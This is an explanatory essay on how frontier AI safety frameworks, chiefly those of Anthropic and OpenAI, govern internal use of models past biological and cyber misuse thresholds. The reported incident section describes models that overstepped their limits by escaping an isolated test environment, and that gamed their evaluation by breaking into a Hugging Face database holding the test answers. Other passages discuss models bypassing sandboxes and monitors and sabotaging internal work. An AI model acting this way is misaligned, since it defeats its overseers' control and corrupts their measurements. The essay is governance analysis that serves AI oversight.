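# How frontier safety frameworks treat internal use after a misuse capability threshold is crossed

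## What is a misuse threshold, and what counts as internal use?

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out in advance what it will do if one of its models becomes able to help people cause very large harm. ("Frontier" models are those at the current limit of capability.) These frameworks clearly apply to public release, but it is less clear what they mean for the developer's own staff. Suppose tests show that an unreleased model could help a novice, someone with only basic technical training, make a known biological weapon. The company holds back the release, but its researchers would still like to use the model to test it further, build filters that might make release safe, train its successor, or write code. Whether they may do so depends on the detailed wording of the framework.

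The ability in this example crosses a misuse threshold, a level of biological, chemical or cyber capability at which a model could help a malicious person cause very large harm and the developer must add protective measures. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a threshold in nearly the same words. OpenAI counts harm as severe only on the scale of thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also compares the model's help with what the same novice could do using the tools of 2021, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would have found then does not qualify.

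### The conditional rule

The general pattern predates all the current texts. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced it in 2023. The UK government's *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023) described it before the first AI Safety Summit: a developer names its risk thresholds in advance, commits to specific mitigations at each one, and prepares to pause development or deployment if it reaches a threshold without them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, in an edition that predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy, lists twelve developers with such a policy.

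The commitment requires the developer to add a safeguard only once a capability appears. People who disagree about how dangerous future models will be can still accept such a rule, because they only have to agree on what evidence should change the company's conduct.

The third part of every such rule is the activity that must wait until the safeguard is ready. A rule that only bars release until the filters work lets researchers carry on, while a rule that bars further development stops them. OpenAI uses both forms. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that a model needs safeguards before deployment at the High threshold, and during development too at the more severe Critical threshold.

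Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes more judgment than the if-then form suggests. OpenAI runs automated tests with pre-set scores and commissions deeper expert studies when the results warrant them. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and decides. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. A company may also act when it is only unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened controls on Astra, then unreleased, because it could not rule out that the model had reached Critical.

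Three frameworks matter most here.

- Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company first issued in September 2023 and rewrote comprehensively in February 2026; the latest version that Anthropic (2026) lists is 3.3, in effect since 26 May 2026. Earlier versions attached a set of stronger safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) to certain thresholds, and the rewrite added published Risk Reports covering all the company's deployed models.
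- OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, whose latest published version appears to be version 2, dated 15 April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach, but by August the company was rewriting it, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported.
- Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) stands at version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026. Its thresholds go by the name of critical capability levels (CCLs), and version 3.1 added a lower tier for harm that would be significant but short of severe.

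### Three routes to harm

A model that could help someone make a weapon harms nobody while it is merely stored on a server, because the capability causes harm only when someone uses it.

The most obvious way a model's dangerous capabilities could lead to harm is that a malicious user asks for help and gets it. Deployment safeguards against this include trained refusals, classifiers that block requests, monitoring of use, and vetting of users. OpenAI groups the arguments a developer can make about such safeguards into three kinds: users cannot get dangerous help from the model, monitors catch them in time if they can, or the people with access are trustworthy. The third argument is easy to make when the users are the company's own employees, which partly explains why a developer might see little need for refusals in internal use.

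The weights are the trained numbers that make up a model, and anyone who copies them can run it without the developer's restrictions. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, includes figures that show why someone might steal them. Reported training costs were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The thief would also need to know the model's architecture, but might be able to infer it from the weights. Security safeguards have to prevent the theft because refusals and filters offer little protection afterwards, when the thief can remove them.

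In the third route, a model causes harm by acting outside its instructions, without a malicious person directing it. Misalignment safeguards are meant to prevent this by restricting the model's permissions, requiring human approval for risky actions, monitoring what the model does, and testing whether it behaves as intended. Such a case occurred in July 2026. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* recounts how OpenAI models running without guardrails, during a test of their hacking ability, escaped an isolated environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools and data. The database held the answers to the test. OpenAI has separately described misaligned actions by a model that its staff were using internally.

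The companies group these measures in different ways. OpenAI gives each of the three kinds its own section in an appendix. Google DeepMind uses two categories, security and deployment, and puts measures against misaligned behaviour under deployment. It still covers misuse and misalignment in separate chapters with different rules, so a reader who sees "deployment mitigations" has to check which danger they are for. Some measures also address more than one danger. Google DeepMind points out that security against theft also helps if the model tries to copy itself out.

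An employee can take any of the three routes. One who asks the model for help with a pathogen is a malicious user, possibly with a less restricted copy than any customer has. One who sells the weights to a foreign government is a thief. An employee with access to training or to an agent's instructions is also well placed to subvert the model, and OpenAI's misalignment safeguards cover subverted models as well as those that go wrong on their own. Transformer describes a mixture of theft and subversion, in which an insider gets an otherwise well-behaved model to hand over its own weights. A rule about outside customers will therefore miss most of the insider problem, and a rule about theft will cover only part of it. The companies have been cautious about promising more protection against insiders. Google DeepMind considers background checks and access restrictions enough against insider misuse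 for now, and in May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the scope of its ASL-3 security standard.

### Four kinds of internal use

"Internal use" covers everything a developer does with a model before or apart from release. RAND splits it into model training, a research environment and internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, has two internal stages, research in sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and internal deployment. Both sources divide internal use by where the model runs and what it can reach. For a misuse threshold, the purpose of the work also matters, and dividing internal use by purpose gives four activities.

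Capability testing comes first, because developers need it to know whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon: coming up with the idea, acquiring the material, growing it, formulating it and releasing it. They also check whether the model can use relevant tools directly, for example to order ingredients online. If a framework banned all internal use once a model reached the threshold, it would also ban the tests that could show the first result was wrong.

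Safety research means using the model to build and attack safeguards, or to study how it misbehaves. It overlaps with testing, but its product is a better defence rather than a measurement.

Capabilities research and further training aim to produce a stronger model. Researchers may fine-tune the existing model, continue its reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), or have it help design the next one. This is the internal use that may strengthen the dangerous ability itself, and it has the most commercial value to the developer.

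The last kind of internal use is everyday staff work, usually called internal deployment. Staff rely on the model for practical jobs and connect it to real systems. ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on OpenAI's November post, says staff can give such models access to the wider internet, Slack, code repositories and internal infrastructure. Transformer cites Anthropic's disclosure that its model Claude writes more than 80% of the company's internal code.

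These categories overlap. An engineer who has a model write training code is doing both everyday work and capabilities research, and a training run usually includes tests. Still, a company can distinguish them when it has to. While OpenAI was moving its research to better-secured computing environments in August 2026, it gave priority to safety and alignment work, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). That decision, made under pressure, concerned the order of the migration and was much narrower than a standing rule that safety research may continue where other research must stop.

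Testing and much safety research often require a "helpful-only" model, a version that its developer has not trained to decline harmful requests. If a model declines a question about growing a pathogen, the tester cannot tell whether the model could have answered it. A determined user might get around the refusal with a jailbreak, a prompt that defeats safety training, and someone who stole the model could train the refusal away. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on these evaluations, at its highest settings and with the best supporting software available, to approximate what a capable adversary could extract.

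Safety researchers also need a supply of dangerous answers when they test whether a filter catches them. Anthropic acknowledged in October 2024 that safety testing might mean adjusting its standard safeguards, and planned to vet outside partners more closely to compensate.

The copy of a model that is most useful for studying a danger is also the worst one to lose. A framework that required refusals in every internal copy would make it very hard to test whether a model had crossed its thresholds. Developers therefore have to protect copies without refusals in other ways, mainly by limiting who may use them and what the model can reach. The models that got into Hugging Face were running without guardrails for this kind of test.

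### RAND's five security levels

For security, the frameworks rely on outside work, above all RAND's scale of five security levels, SL1 to SL5. Each level describes the attacker that a system should be able to stop. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of stealing weights, and rated from 1 to 5 how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. As a starting rule, they then assigned each countermeasure to the lowest level whose attacker could realistically carry out the attack it counters.

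| Level | Attacker the system should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
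| SL4 | Leading cyber-capable institutions in their standard operations | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | The most capable institutions in their top-priority operations | The handful of operations that the strongest states put first |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. The step from SL2 to SL3 matters most for internal use, because SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Google DeepMind recommends an intermediate level for its misuse thresholds, "Security Level 2+", which adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to SL2. The company adopts RAND's goals but does not commit to RAND's specific measures. OpenAI instead refers to general security standards such as ISO 27001.

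RAND said that nobody could achieve SL5, the top level of its scale, in 2024, and that reaching it would probably require help from the national security community. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a later draft standard for that level. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* applies a similar five-level scheme to research know-how, which thieves might want as well as model weights. An employee can give away some of this know-how in a short conversation.

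Measures that protect model weights from theft also restrict legitimate researchers. At SL3, authorised staff work with the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. At SL5, weights outside production use are kept on a network with no connection to the outside world. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access. Some thought the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND suggests a better interface, because most uses of a model do not require free access to the weights. Researchers who study a model's internals are probably the hardest to accommodate, since they want to look at the weights themselves.

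## What does Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy allow inside the company?

Anthropic has issued nine versions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since September 2023, and the latest appears to be version 3.4 (2026), in force since 8 July 2026. Under the two 2025 versions, staff could keep working with a model that had crossed a biological threshold, and could train a stronger one, as long as the weights were secure. The February 2026 rewrite removed that condition. The policy now contains recommendations for the whole industry and a plan to keep Anthropic's existing protections, but very little about employees who use a dangerous model with permission.

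### The early versions

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a promise not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm until the company had measures to keep the risk acceptable. Read literally, that promise leaves little room for internal research on an unprotected model, because Anthropic should not have trained one.

In version 1.0, "ASL-3" could describe a model or a set of safeguards. Version 2.0, from October 2024, used the term only for safeguards and specified which ones each capability threshold called for. Anthropic also let the ASL-3 Deployment Standard vary with the setting. A system open to the general public still had to pass intensive red-teaming, in which testers try to break the safeguards. For internal use, safety testing and release to sufficiently trusted users, Anthropic instead asked for access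 controls and monitoring. From then on, a researcher could use a model past the threshold without the filters built for customers.

By 2025 the policy had four thresholds, plus one capability that Anthropic only watched. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

| Capability in version 2.2 | What the model can do | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons | ASL-3 Deployment and Security Standards |
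| CBRN-4 | Substantially improve the weapons work of a moderately resourced state | ASL-4 Deployment and Security Standards, which Anthropic had yet to write |
| AI R&D-4 | Fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic | ASL-3 Security Standard, and a written case that misalignment risks are acceptable |
| AI R&D-5 | Dramatically speed up the growth of AI capability | At least the ASL-4 Security Standard, and probably a written case |
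| Cyber operations | Significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive attacks | None set; ongoing assessment |

Only the CBRN thresholds required both deployment and security standards. A model that could automate a junior researcher's work needed better protection against theft, but Anthropic did not require ASL-3 filters for it. The policy therefore separated the two kinds of standard, and a threshold could trigger either one alone.

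Anthropic judged whether a model had reached CBRN-3 by comparing what an attacker could achieve with full access to the model against what the same attacker could achieve with the online resources available in 2023. It assumed the attacker had funding and up to a year, but no specialised expertise at the start.

### What ASL-3 required

Anthropic defined a Deployment Standard as the measures that keep use safe for its customers and its own employees. "Deployment" in the 2025 texts therefore includes internal use.

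To meet the ASL-3 Deployment Standard, Anthropic had to map how someone could misuse the model catastrophically and build several layers of defence against that misuse. It also had to fix jailbreaks quickly and decide in advance what evidence would show that the system was operating within the accepted risk. For generally accessible systems only, red-teaming had to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous help consistently. Anthropic could give trusted users a version with reduced safeguards if other controls gave equivalent assurance. Its examples of such controls were vetting, secure access, monitoring, stored logs and an incident response plan.

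Anthropic's rules required staff to test versions of a model without harmlessness training when judging whether it had crossed a threshold. At a minimum, staff had to fine-tune the model to refuse as little as possible.

The ASL-3 Security Standard required Anthropic to be highly protected against theft of the model's weights by most attackers, including criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and its own employees. State-sponsored programmes were in scope only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. The standard excluded state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic and about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. Anthropic expected further testing to confirm that the model would add little to the harm these attackers could already do. The company estimated that security at this level would occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

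In October 2024 Anthropic published a non-binding outline of its planned controls, which included research tools that work without direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would have to justify the request, use a hardware key and get another employee's approval. They would then receive temporary access with the fewest possible permissions. The company also planned to use fake weights as bait for intruders. These rules slow research but don't restrict its purpose, so someone who wants to build a more capable model follows the same procedure as someone who studies biological safeguards.

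### When a standard was not yet met

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy set rules for the period when a model had crossed a threshold but the safeguards were not ready. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversaw the policy, could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance as the full standard but were quicker to set up. For deployment, these might include blocking certain answers, switching users to a weaker model in a dangerous domain, or making the monitors more sensitive. For security, the company could move the weights to an isolated, single-purpose network.

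If no interim measure was good enough, Anthropic promised to withdraw the model from users or, where the problem was security, to delete the weights. Deletion would have ended all internal research on that model. Anthropic thought deletion would rarely be necessary because the model could be moved to an isolated network instead, where a small team could presumably have kept working on it.

The policy also barred Anthropic from training any model with capabilities comparable to or greater than those of the model that required the ASL-3 Security Standard until the company had met that standard. Anthropic would monitor models during pretraining, the long first phase of training, and pause if one reached that level. A model counted as comparable if it had at least as much "effective compute", a measure that counts better algorithms as additional computing power.

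Anthropic stated in a footnote that it considered meeting the Security Standard sufficient to continue training, even if it had not met the Deployment Standard. Without the footnote, the main text could be read as requiring both standards for training, because Anthropic wrote there that it would restrict deployment and further scaling if it could not show that it had met the required safeguards.

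That footnote is the clearest statement in any version of the policy on whether crossing a misuse threshold stops internal research. If the weights were secure but the filters were unfinished, Anthropic could not release the model to customers but could train its successor. Training had to pause if the weights were not secure, even if the filters were finished. This is presumably because filters protect against misuse by people who can send requests to the model, and a model still in training has no outside users. The Deployment Standard still applied to employees who ran the finished model, but for them it meant access controls and monitoring.

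The rule made no exception for safety research. Whether training had to pause depended on the capability of the model being trained, so Anthropic would also have had to stop a run meant to produce a safer but equally capable model. Staff could still use the existing model to build or attack safeguards, because the pause applied to training.

### The insiders who fell out of scope

The Security Standard listed internal employees among the attackers it covered, but a footnote excluded some of them. In version 2.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (March 2025), the exception was narrow. The company would mitigate most insider risk, but not the risk from highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

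Anthropic widened the exception on 14 May 2025, about a week before it first activated ASL-3, for Claude Opus 4. Under version 2.2, which it called a minor revision, Anthropic promises robust controls only against "basic" insider risk, not against sophisticated insiders or insiders compromised by a state.

Excluding sophisticated insiders is a larger change than the word "sophisticated" suggests, because the definitions depend on access rather than skill. A basic insider has no access, standing or temporary, to the systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has such access or can request it for a limited time, so an ordinary engineer who can apply for an afternoon's access counts as one. The people who train and study the model are the most likely to have this access, so the exclusion mainly covers the researchers whose internal use is at issue here.

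Anthropic gave its reasons in the changelog. The concern behind CBRN-3 is that large numbers of people could use a model without safeguards. Anthropic thought this was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak, a single technique that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, than through theft of the model's weights. Few employees could steal the weights, so in its view they did not significantly change the risk. For AI R&D-4, the main worry was that an AI system would sabotage work inside the company, which it could do without being stolen.

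The argument is reasonable for an employee who would keep the stolen weights private, but weaker for one who would sell or publish them, because a single leak could give many people a copy without safeguards, the outcome Anthropic feared from jailbreaks. Anthropic would have to argue that such a leak is improbable, and it gave no estimate. The change also left Anthropic's standard short of RAND's SL3, which is meant to stop insiders.

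The exclusion applied only to theft. An employee with access to the weights was still a user under the Deployment Standard, so Anthropic had to control and monitor what they asked the model to do. This requirement is much harder to find in the 2026 rewrite.

### One column for the company, another for the industry

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, effective 24 February 2026, replaced the thresholds and required standards with a three-column table. The left column lists capabilities and ways of using AI. The middle column summarises what Anthropic plans to do about each regardless of what other companies do, and the right column summarises what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do.

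Anthropic explained the split between the two columns as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic therefore dropped its promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. It treats the measures in the right column as goals and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

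Version 3.4 has the same four rows, with some changes to the thresholds.

| Row in version 3.4 | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep or improve the ASL-3 protections | A strong argument that individuals and small teams gain no significant help; precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, over a wider set of uses | The same to a higher standard, with security roughly at RAND's SL4 |
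| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Publish the state of capabilities, behaviour and monitoring | A strong argument against serious sabotage, probably with internal monitoring and restrictions on AI |
| Automated research in key domains | Ambitious security projects; logs of all critical AI development | Security roughly at SL4, and protection against malicious insiders |

Radiological and nuclear weapons, which the 2025 thresholds included, no longer appear in the rows on weapons.

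For known weapons, Anthropic's own plan seems to go further than its advice to others. Anthropic itself plans to maintain ASL-3, whose scope includes organised crime and corporate spies. Its recommendation to others mentions only opportunistic theft. In 2025 the company used almost the same words for its weaker ASL-2 Security Standard, which was supposed to stop most opportunistic attackers.

For novel weapons, by contrast, Anthropic recommends stronger security for the industry than the minimum it plans for itself. It recommends security roughly in line with SL4, RAND's level for state-sponsored attackers, though it adds that the right level depends on which attackers remain outside a credible safety regime. For itself, it plans protections at least as strong as ASL-3. In version 2.2, Anthropic expected the nearest equivalent threshold, CBRN-4, to require ASL-4, including security against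 theft by states. Version 3.0 has no ASL-4 standard because Anthropic had come to think that fixed lists of controls for future models were too rigid, and preferred to specify what a developer should be able to argue.

In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, judged that it is better on balance to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company will not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the new text a plan of action and warned readers not to treat it as a set of commitments.

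### A researcher with a model past a biological threshold

In both biological rows, the recommendation concerns people who might cause catastrophic harm through "product surfaces or via theft of model weights". Suppose an Anthropic researcher uses a model that has crossed the threshold for known weapons, and that does not refuse requests, to produce dangerous answers for testing a filter. The phrase does not cover this researcher, who is neither using a product nor stealing weights.

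Anthropic does not define "product surfaces", but in the row on automated research it asks developers to take account of internal tools that are "less restricted than product surfaces". Internal tools are therefore not product surfaces, so the biological rows do not cover them, whatever the purpose of the work. The researcher could use the same model to write code for a more capable successor, and the two biological rows would still not rule it out.

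Version 3.4 does not clearly preserve Anthropic's old duty to control and monitor internal use. A stricter reading is possible because Anthropic plans to maintain its ASL-3 protections, and the 2025 ASL-3 Deployment Standard covered employees. But in version 3.4 Anthropic links the phrase "ASL-3 protections" to its announcement that it was activating them, not to the earlier standard. It lists classifiers, access controls for trusted users who are exempt from the classifiers, bug bounties, threat intelligence and several security controls. The access controls might well cover staff, but the text does not make that clear, and Anthropic could have kept the word "employees" if it wanted to bind itself on this point.

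Anthropic's published safety goals also focus on external use. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed a red-teaming goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. The goal was to find at least as many ways around its chemical and biological classifiers as all the participants in its bug bounty combined, and Anthropic built an automated system to do it. That work makes it harder for customers to get help with a weapon, but it doesn't affect employees whose copy of the model has no classifier.

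The recommendation in the row for novel weapons goes slightly further. It includes protection against "unauthorized access to or modification of models", which could cover an employee who removes safeguards or accesses a model without permission. It still does not cover an employee with legitimate access and bad intentions.

The policy no longer requires Anthropic to pause training when a model crosses either biological threshold, and it no longer includes the rule that tied training to the Security Standard. The only remaining commitments to delay development apply to models at the automated research threshold and depend on competitors. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic made explicit that it may also pause in other circumstances, and in version 3.4 it writes that it would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer, but the decision remains the company's.

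Anthropic's reporting rules for internal models have also narrowed. Under version 3.0, the company's Risk Reports had to cover a model in internal use if it posed significant risks beyond those of the public models, under any of the four rows. By version 3.4, they have to cover an internal model only if the added risk relates to misalignment or automated research. An unreleased model whose only new danger was biological would not have to be covered until Anthropic released it.

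Anthropic monitors internal use, but explains this mainly as a defence against misbehaviour by the model. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes the monitoring in detail in the chapter on misalignment, including sandboxes and classifiers that block actions in internal deployments. Some of these measures might also catch an employee who asks for help with a pathogen, but the biological rows would not be the reason they exist.

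### A new definition of novel weapons

Version 3.3, effective 26 May 2026, changed the threshold for novel weapons but not the corresponding safeguards. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, make and use weapons that could cause far more damage than COVID-19.

A model crosses the new threshold if it can replace the scarce human expertise that now limits the development of such weapons. Anthropic describes a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model qualifies if the team could use it to carry out the whole process, from designing the agent through testing and formulation to spreading it, and would otherwise have had to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The baseline is a world with only the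 best AI models of 2023.

Anthropic lowered the required level of harm from far worse than COVID-19 to comparable or worse, which brings more weapons within the definition. But it also raised the level of help a model must provide. A model that significantly sped up one difficult step might have qualified under the old wording, whereas it now has to replace a rare specialist and enable the team to finish the job. The second change probably matters more for most models, so the threshold is likely to be harder to reach than before, although no one can measure either version precisely.

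Anthropic said it changed the wording to follow the threat of concern more closely, and that reason has some merit. "Significantly help" is vague enough to include the help a very good textbook provides, whereas the new wording identifies a bottleneck that evaluators can test for.

The change of threshold makes little practical difference to researchers inside the company, because crossing neither the old threshold nor the new one restricts internal use. The change affects when Anthropic must extend its ASL-3-strength protections to a wider set of uses and when it recommends SL4 to the industry.

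### The missing cyber row

No row in the table concerns cyberattacks. In 2025 Anthropic had named the capability but declined to set a threshold for it. A model with this capability could, for instance, find chains of previously unknown software flaws, write complex malware or run large intrusions that are hard to detect. Anthropic thought that, by the time models reached this level, there might be evidence that stronger safeguards were unnecessary, perhaps because defenders could use the same skills. It promised to run tests before or after release, consult experts, and consider tiered access or a phased release.

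Version 3.0 dropped even this entry, and the later versions have not restored it, so the policy has no cyber threshold. If a model becomes able to carry out devastating cyberattacks and nothing else about it changes, no clause written for that capability requires Anthropic to add filters, strengthen security or limit what its researchers do. This gap is wider than the one for biological capabilities, where the policy does set a threshold and require safeguards, although those safeguards mostly don't cover employees.

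Other rows incidentally provide some cover. A model with exceptional hacking skills is likely to know enough biology to have also crossed the threshold for known weapons. Anthropic's plan to maintain ASL-3 security would then protect its weights from theft for any purpose. The row on misaligned AI could also apply, since a model with those skills and wide access to company systems is well placed for sabotage. But the ASL-3 classifiers were built to address weapons of mass destruction, and the plan for known weapons does not extend them to malware.

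Anthropic can also act on threats not listed in the table. Its Risk Reports must cover the listed threats and may cover others. In April 2026, the company restricted outsiders' access to its model Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability, although the policy did not require it to.

Anthropic handles legal duties, such as those under California's SB 53, in separate compliance documents. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays a complaint by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that the company's "frontier compliance framework" has no binding provisions on internal deployments. If Calvin is right, that framework does not supply the rule the Responsible Scaling Policy lacks on staff use of models with cyber capabilities.

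### When malicious employees enter the table

Only the row on automated research deals directly with an employee who wants to cause harm. There Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would get no significant help in causing a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy, with controls or monitoring strong enough to stop anyone on staff, including the chief executive, from getting around it. The passage does not limit the catastrophe to one domain, so it covers an employee who wants a pathogen as well as one who wants to attack a power grid. In the same row, Anthropic recommends equally broad protection against outside users and thieves, which indirectly brings cyber misuse into the recommendations.

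In version 3.0, the demand for security against insiders begins only at the automated research threshold, and it appears in the column that Anthropic does not promise to follow. Mowshowitz welcomed this part of the policy but overstated it, reading it to mean that security must now protect against insiders.

The threshold is demanding, and version 3.4 gives two ways to reach it. The first is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is for AI progress to double in speed, plausibly in large part because of automated research, with a further acceleration likely to follow. Doubling the speed means making two years' progress in one, so if effective compute normally grows 9-fold in a year, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year at double speed.

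Anthropic narrowed the second route in July 2026. The threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other causes slow it down enough to keep overall progress level. This makes sense for detecting the start of a self-reinforcing acceleration, which is the company's aim, but it is an odd trigger for protection against insiders. The chance that an employee will misuse a biologically capable model depends on what the model can do and who can access it, and hardly at all on whether the whole field is speeding up.

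Even so, the row now applies. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus for investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. The company based this on what it expects from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, it had written that it did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain.

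Whether Anthropic's models had crossed the threshold had been a close call for months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's models as of 15 July already had, though METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low. Zinner adds that, by METR's estimate, Anthropic's private figures implied an acceleration of 1.97, just under the required factor of 2, and that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed the threshold at that point.

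By Anthropic's own account, safety requires that a frontier developer at this stage should be able to show that its most privileged employees could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic has a more modest plan for itself. It intends to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. This might detect a researcher who used a model without refusals for a private project on pathogens, if the project left traces in the logs, but it would not stop an authorised researcher from using the model. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

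## What does OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allow inside the company?

Under version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, OpenAI's staff can keep using, testing and training a model that has reached High in biology, as long as the company guards it against theft. The same applies to a model that has reached High in cybersecurity, except that OpenAI must also add misalignment safeguards before it deploys the model internally on a large scale. If a model reaches Critical in either domain, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development. The framework does not define "development", so it is unclear what staff could still do with a model that already exists.

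### The thresholds in biology and cybersecurity

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High capability level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, while a model at the Critical level could open a route with no ready precedent. The framework's "safeguards against misuse" are deployment safeguards.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What OpenAI requires |
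|---|---|---|
| Biology, High | Meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat | Security controls at the High standard; deployment safeguards before external deployment |
| Biology, Critical | Enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or, with the right equipment attached, make a regulated or new biological threat from start to finish without a human | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |
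| Cyber, High | Remove the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Security controls at the High standard; deployment safeguards for external deployment; misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment |
| Cyber, Critical | Find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them without a human, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

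OpenAI bases its Critical threshold in biology on a new agent comparable to those the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its most dangerous class. Those agents spread easily and kill many of the people they infect. OpenAI thinks a new agent like them could cause millions of deaths.

When a model reaches High capability in biology, OpenAI requires security controls during development but deployment safeguards only before outsiders get access. A company with good security and no working filters could therefore keep the model in-house indefinitely, and its researchers could use it without refusals. Anthropic's 2025 policy made a similar distinction but also required access controls and monitoring for employees, which the biology row of OpenAI's framework does not require.

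Two passages in the Preparedness Framework could together imply a stricter rule, under which an internal agent at High in biology needs deployment safeguards before staff may use it. One applies the framework to significant agents "deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. The other is the general rule that a High model needs safeguards before deployment. The more natural reading is that the biology row takes precedence, since the word "external" in that row would otherwise be redundant. Even on that reading, OpenAI would have to test the internal agent before deploying it and report the results to its Safety Advisory Group.

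### Why hacking ability triggers an internal rule

OpenAI explains the extra requirement in its description of the cyber risk. Some models might be able to bypass the technical safeguards that constrain them, such as sandboxes and monitoring services. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track and reduce every other risk. Those safeguards are software, so a model that is good at breaking into software threatens them directly.

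There is little reason to worry about a model at High in biology acting alone, because knowing how to grow a pathogen does not help it get out of a sandbox, and it would need a person to carry out an attack. The harm OpenAI has in mind is more frequent attacks by terrorists and other non-state actors using known agents. Filters can wait until outsiders get access if the dangerous people are all outside the company, but an employee might also want to make a pathogen. The security controls are the only measure in the biology row that might hinder that employee.

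The difference between the biology and cyber rows matters less for a general-purpose model that has crossed both thresholds, because the stricter cyber row also applies. In February 2026, OpenAI deployed the first model that it treated as High in cybersecurity, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The biology row alone now matters mainly for models that are strong in biology but weaker at hacking.

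The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 was the kind of event OpenAI anticipates in the cyber row, but the row might not have applied. OpenAI requires the misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, but the models were being tested on their hacking ability. OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap at the time. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company acknowledges that it had concentrated on internal deployments and its largest reinforcement learning runs, and had not monitored every run in which a model used tools.

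OpenAI never defines "large-scale". It could mean the number of employees with access, the number of copies running or the computing power those copies use. If ten researchers each ran a thousand agents, the deployment would be small by the first measure and large by the second.

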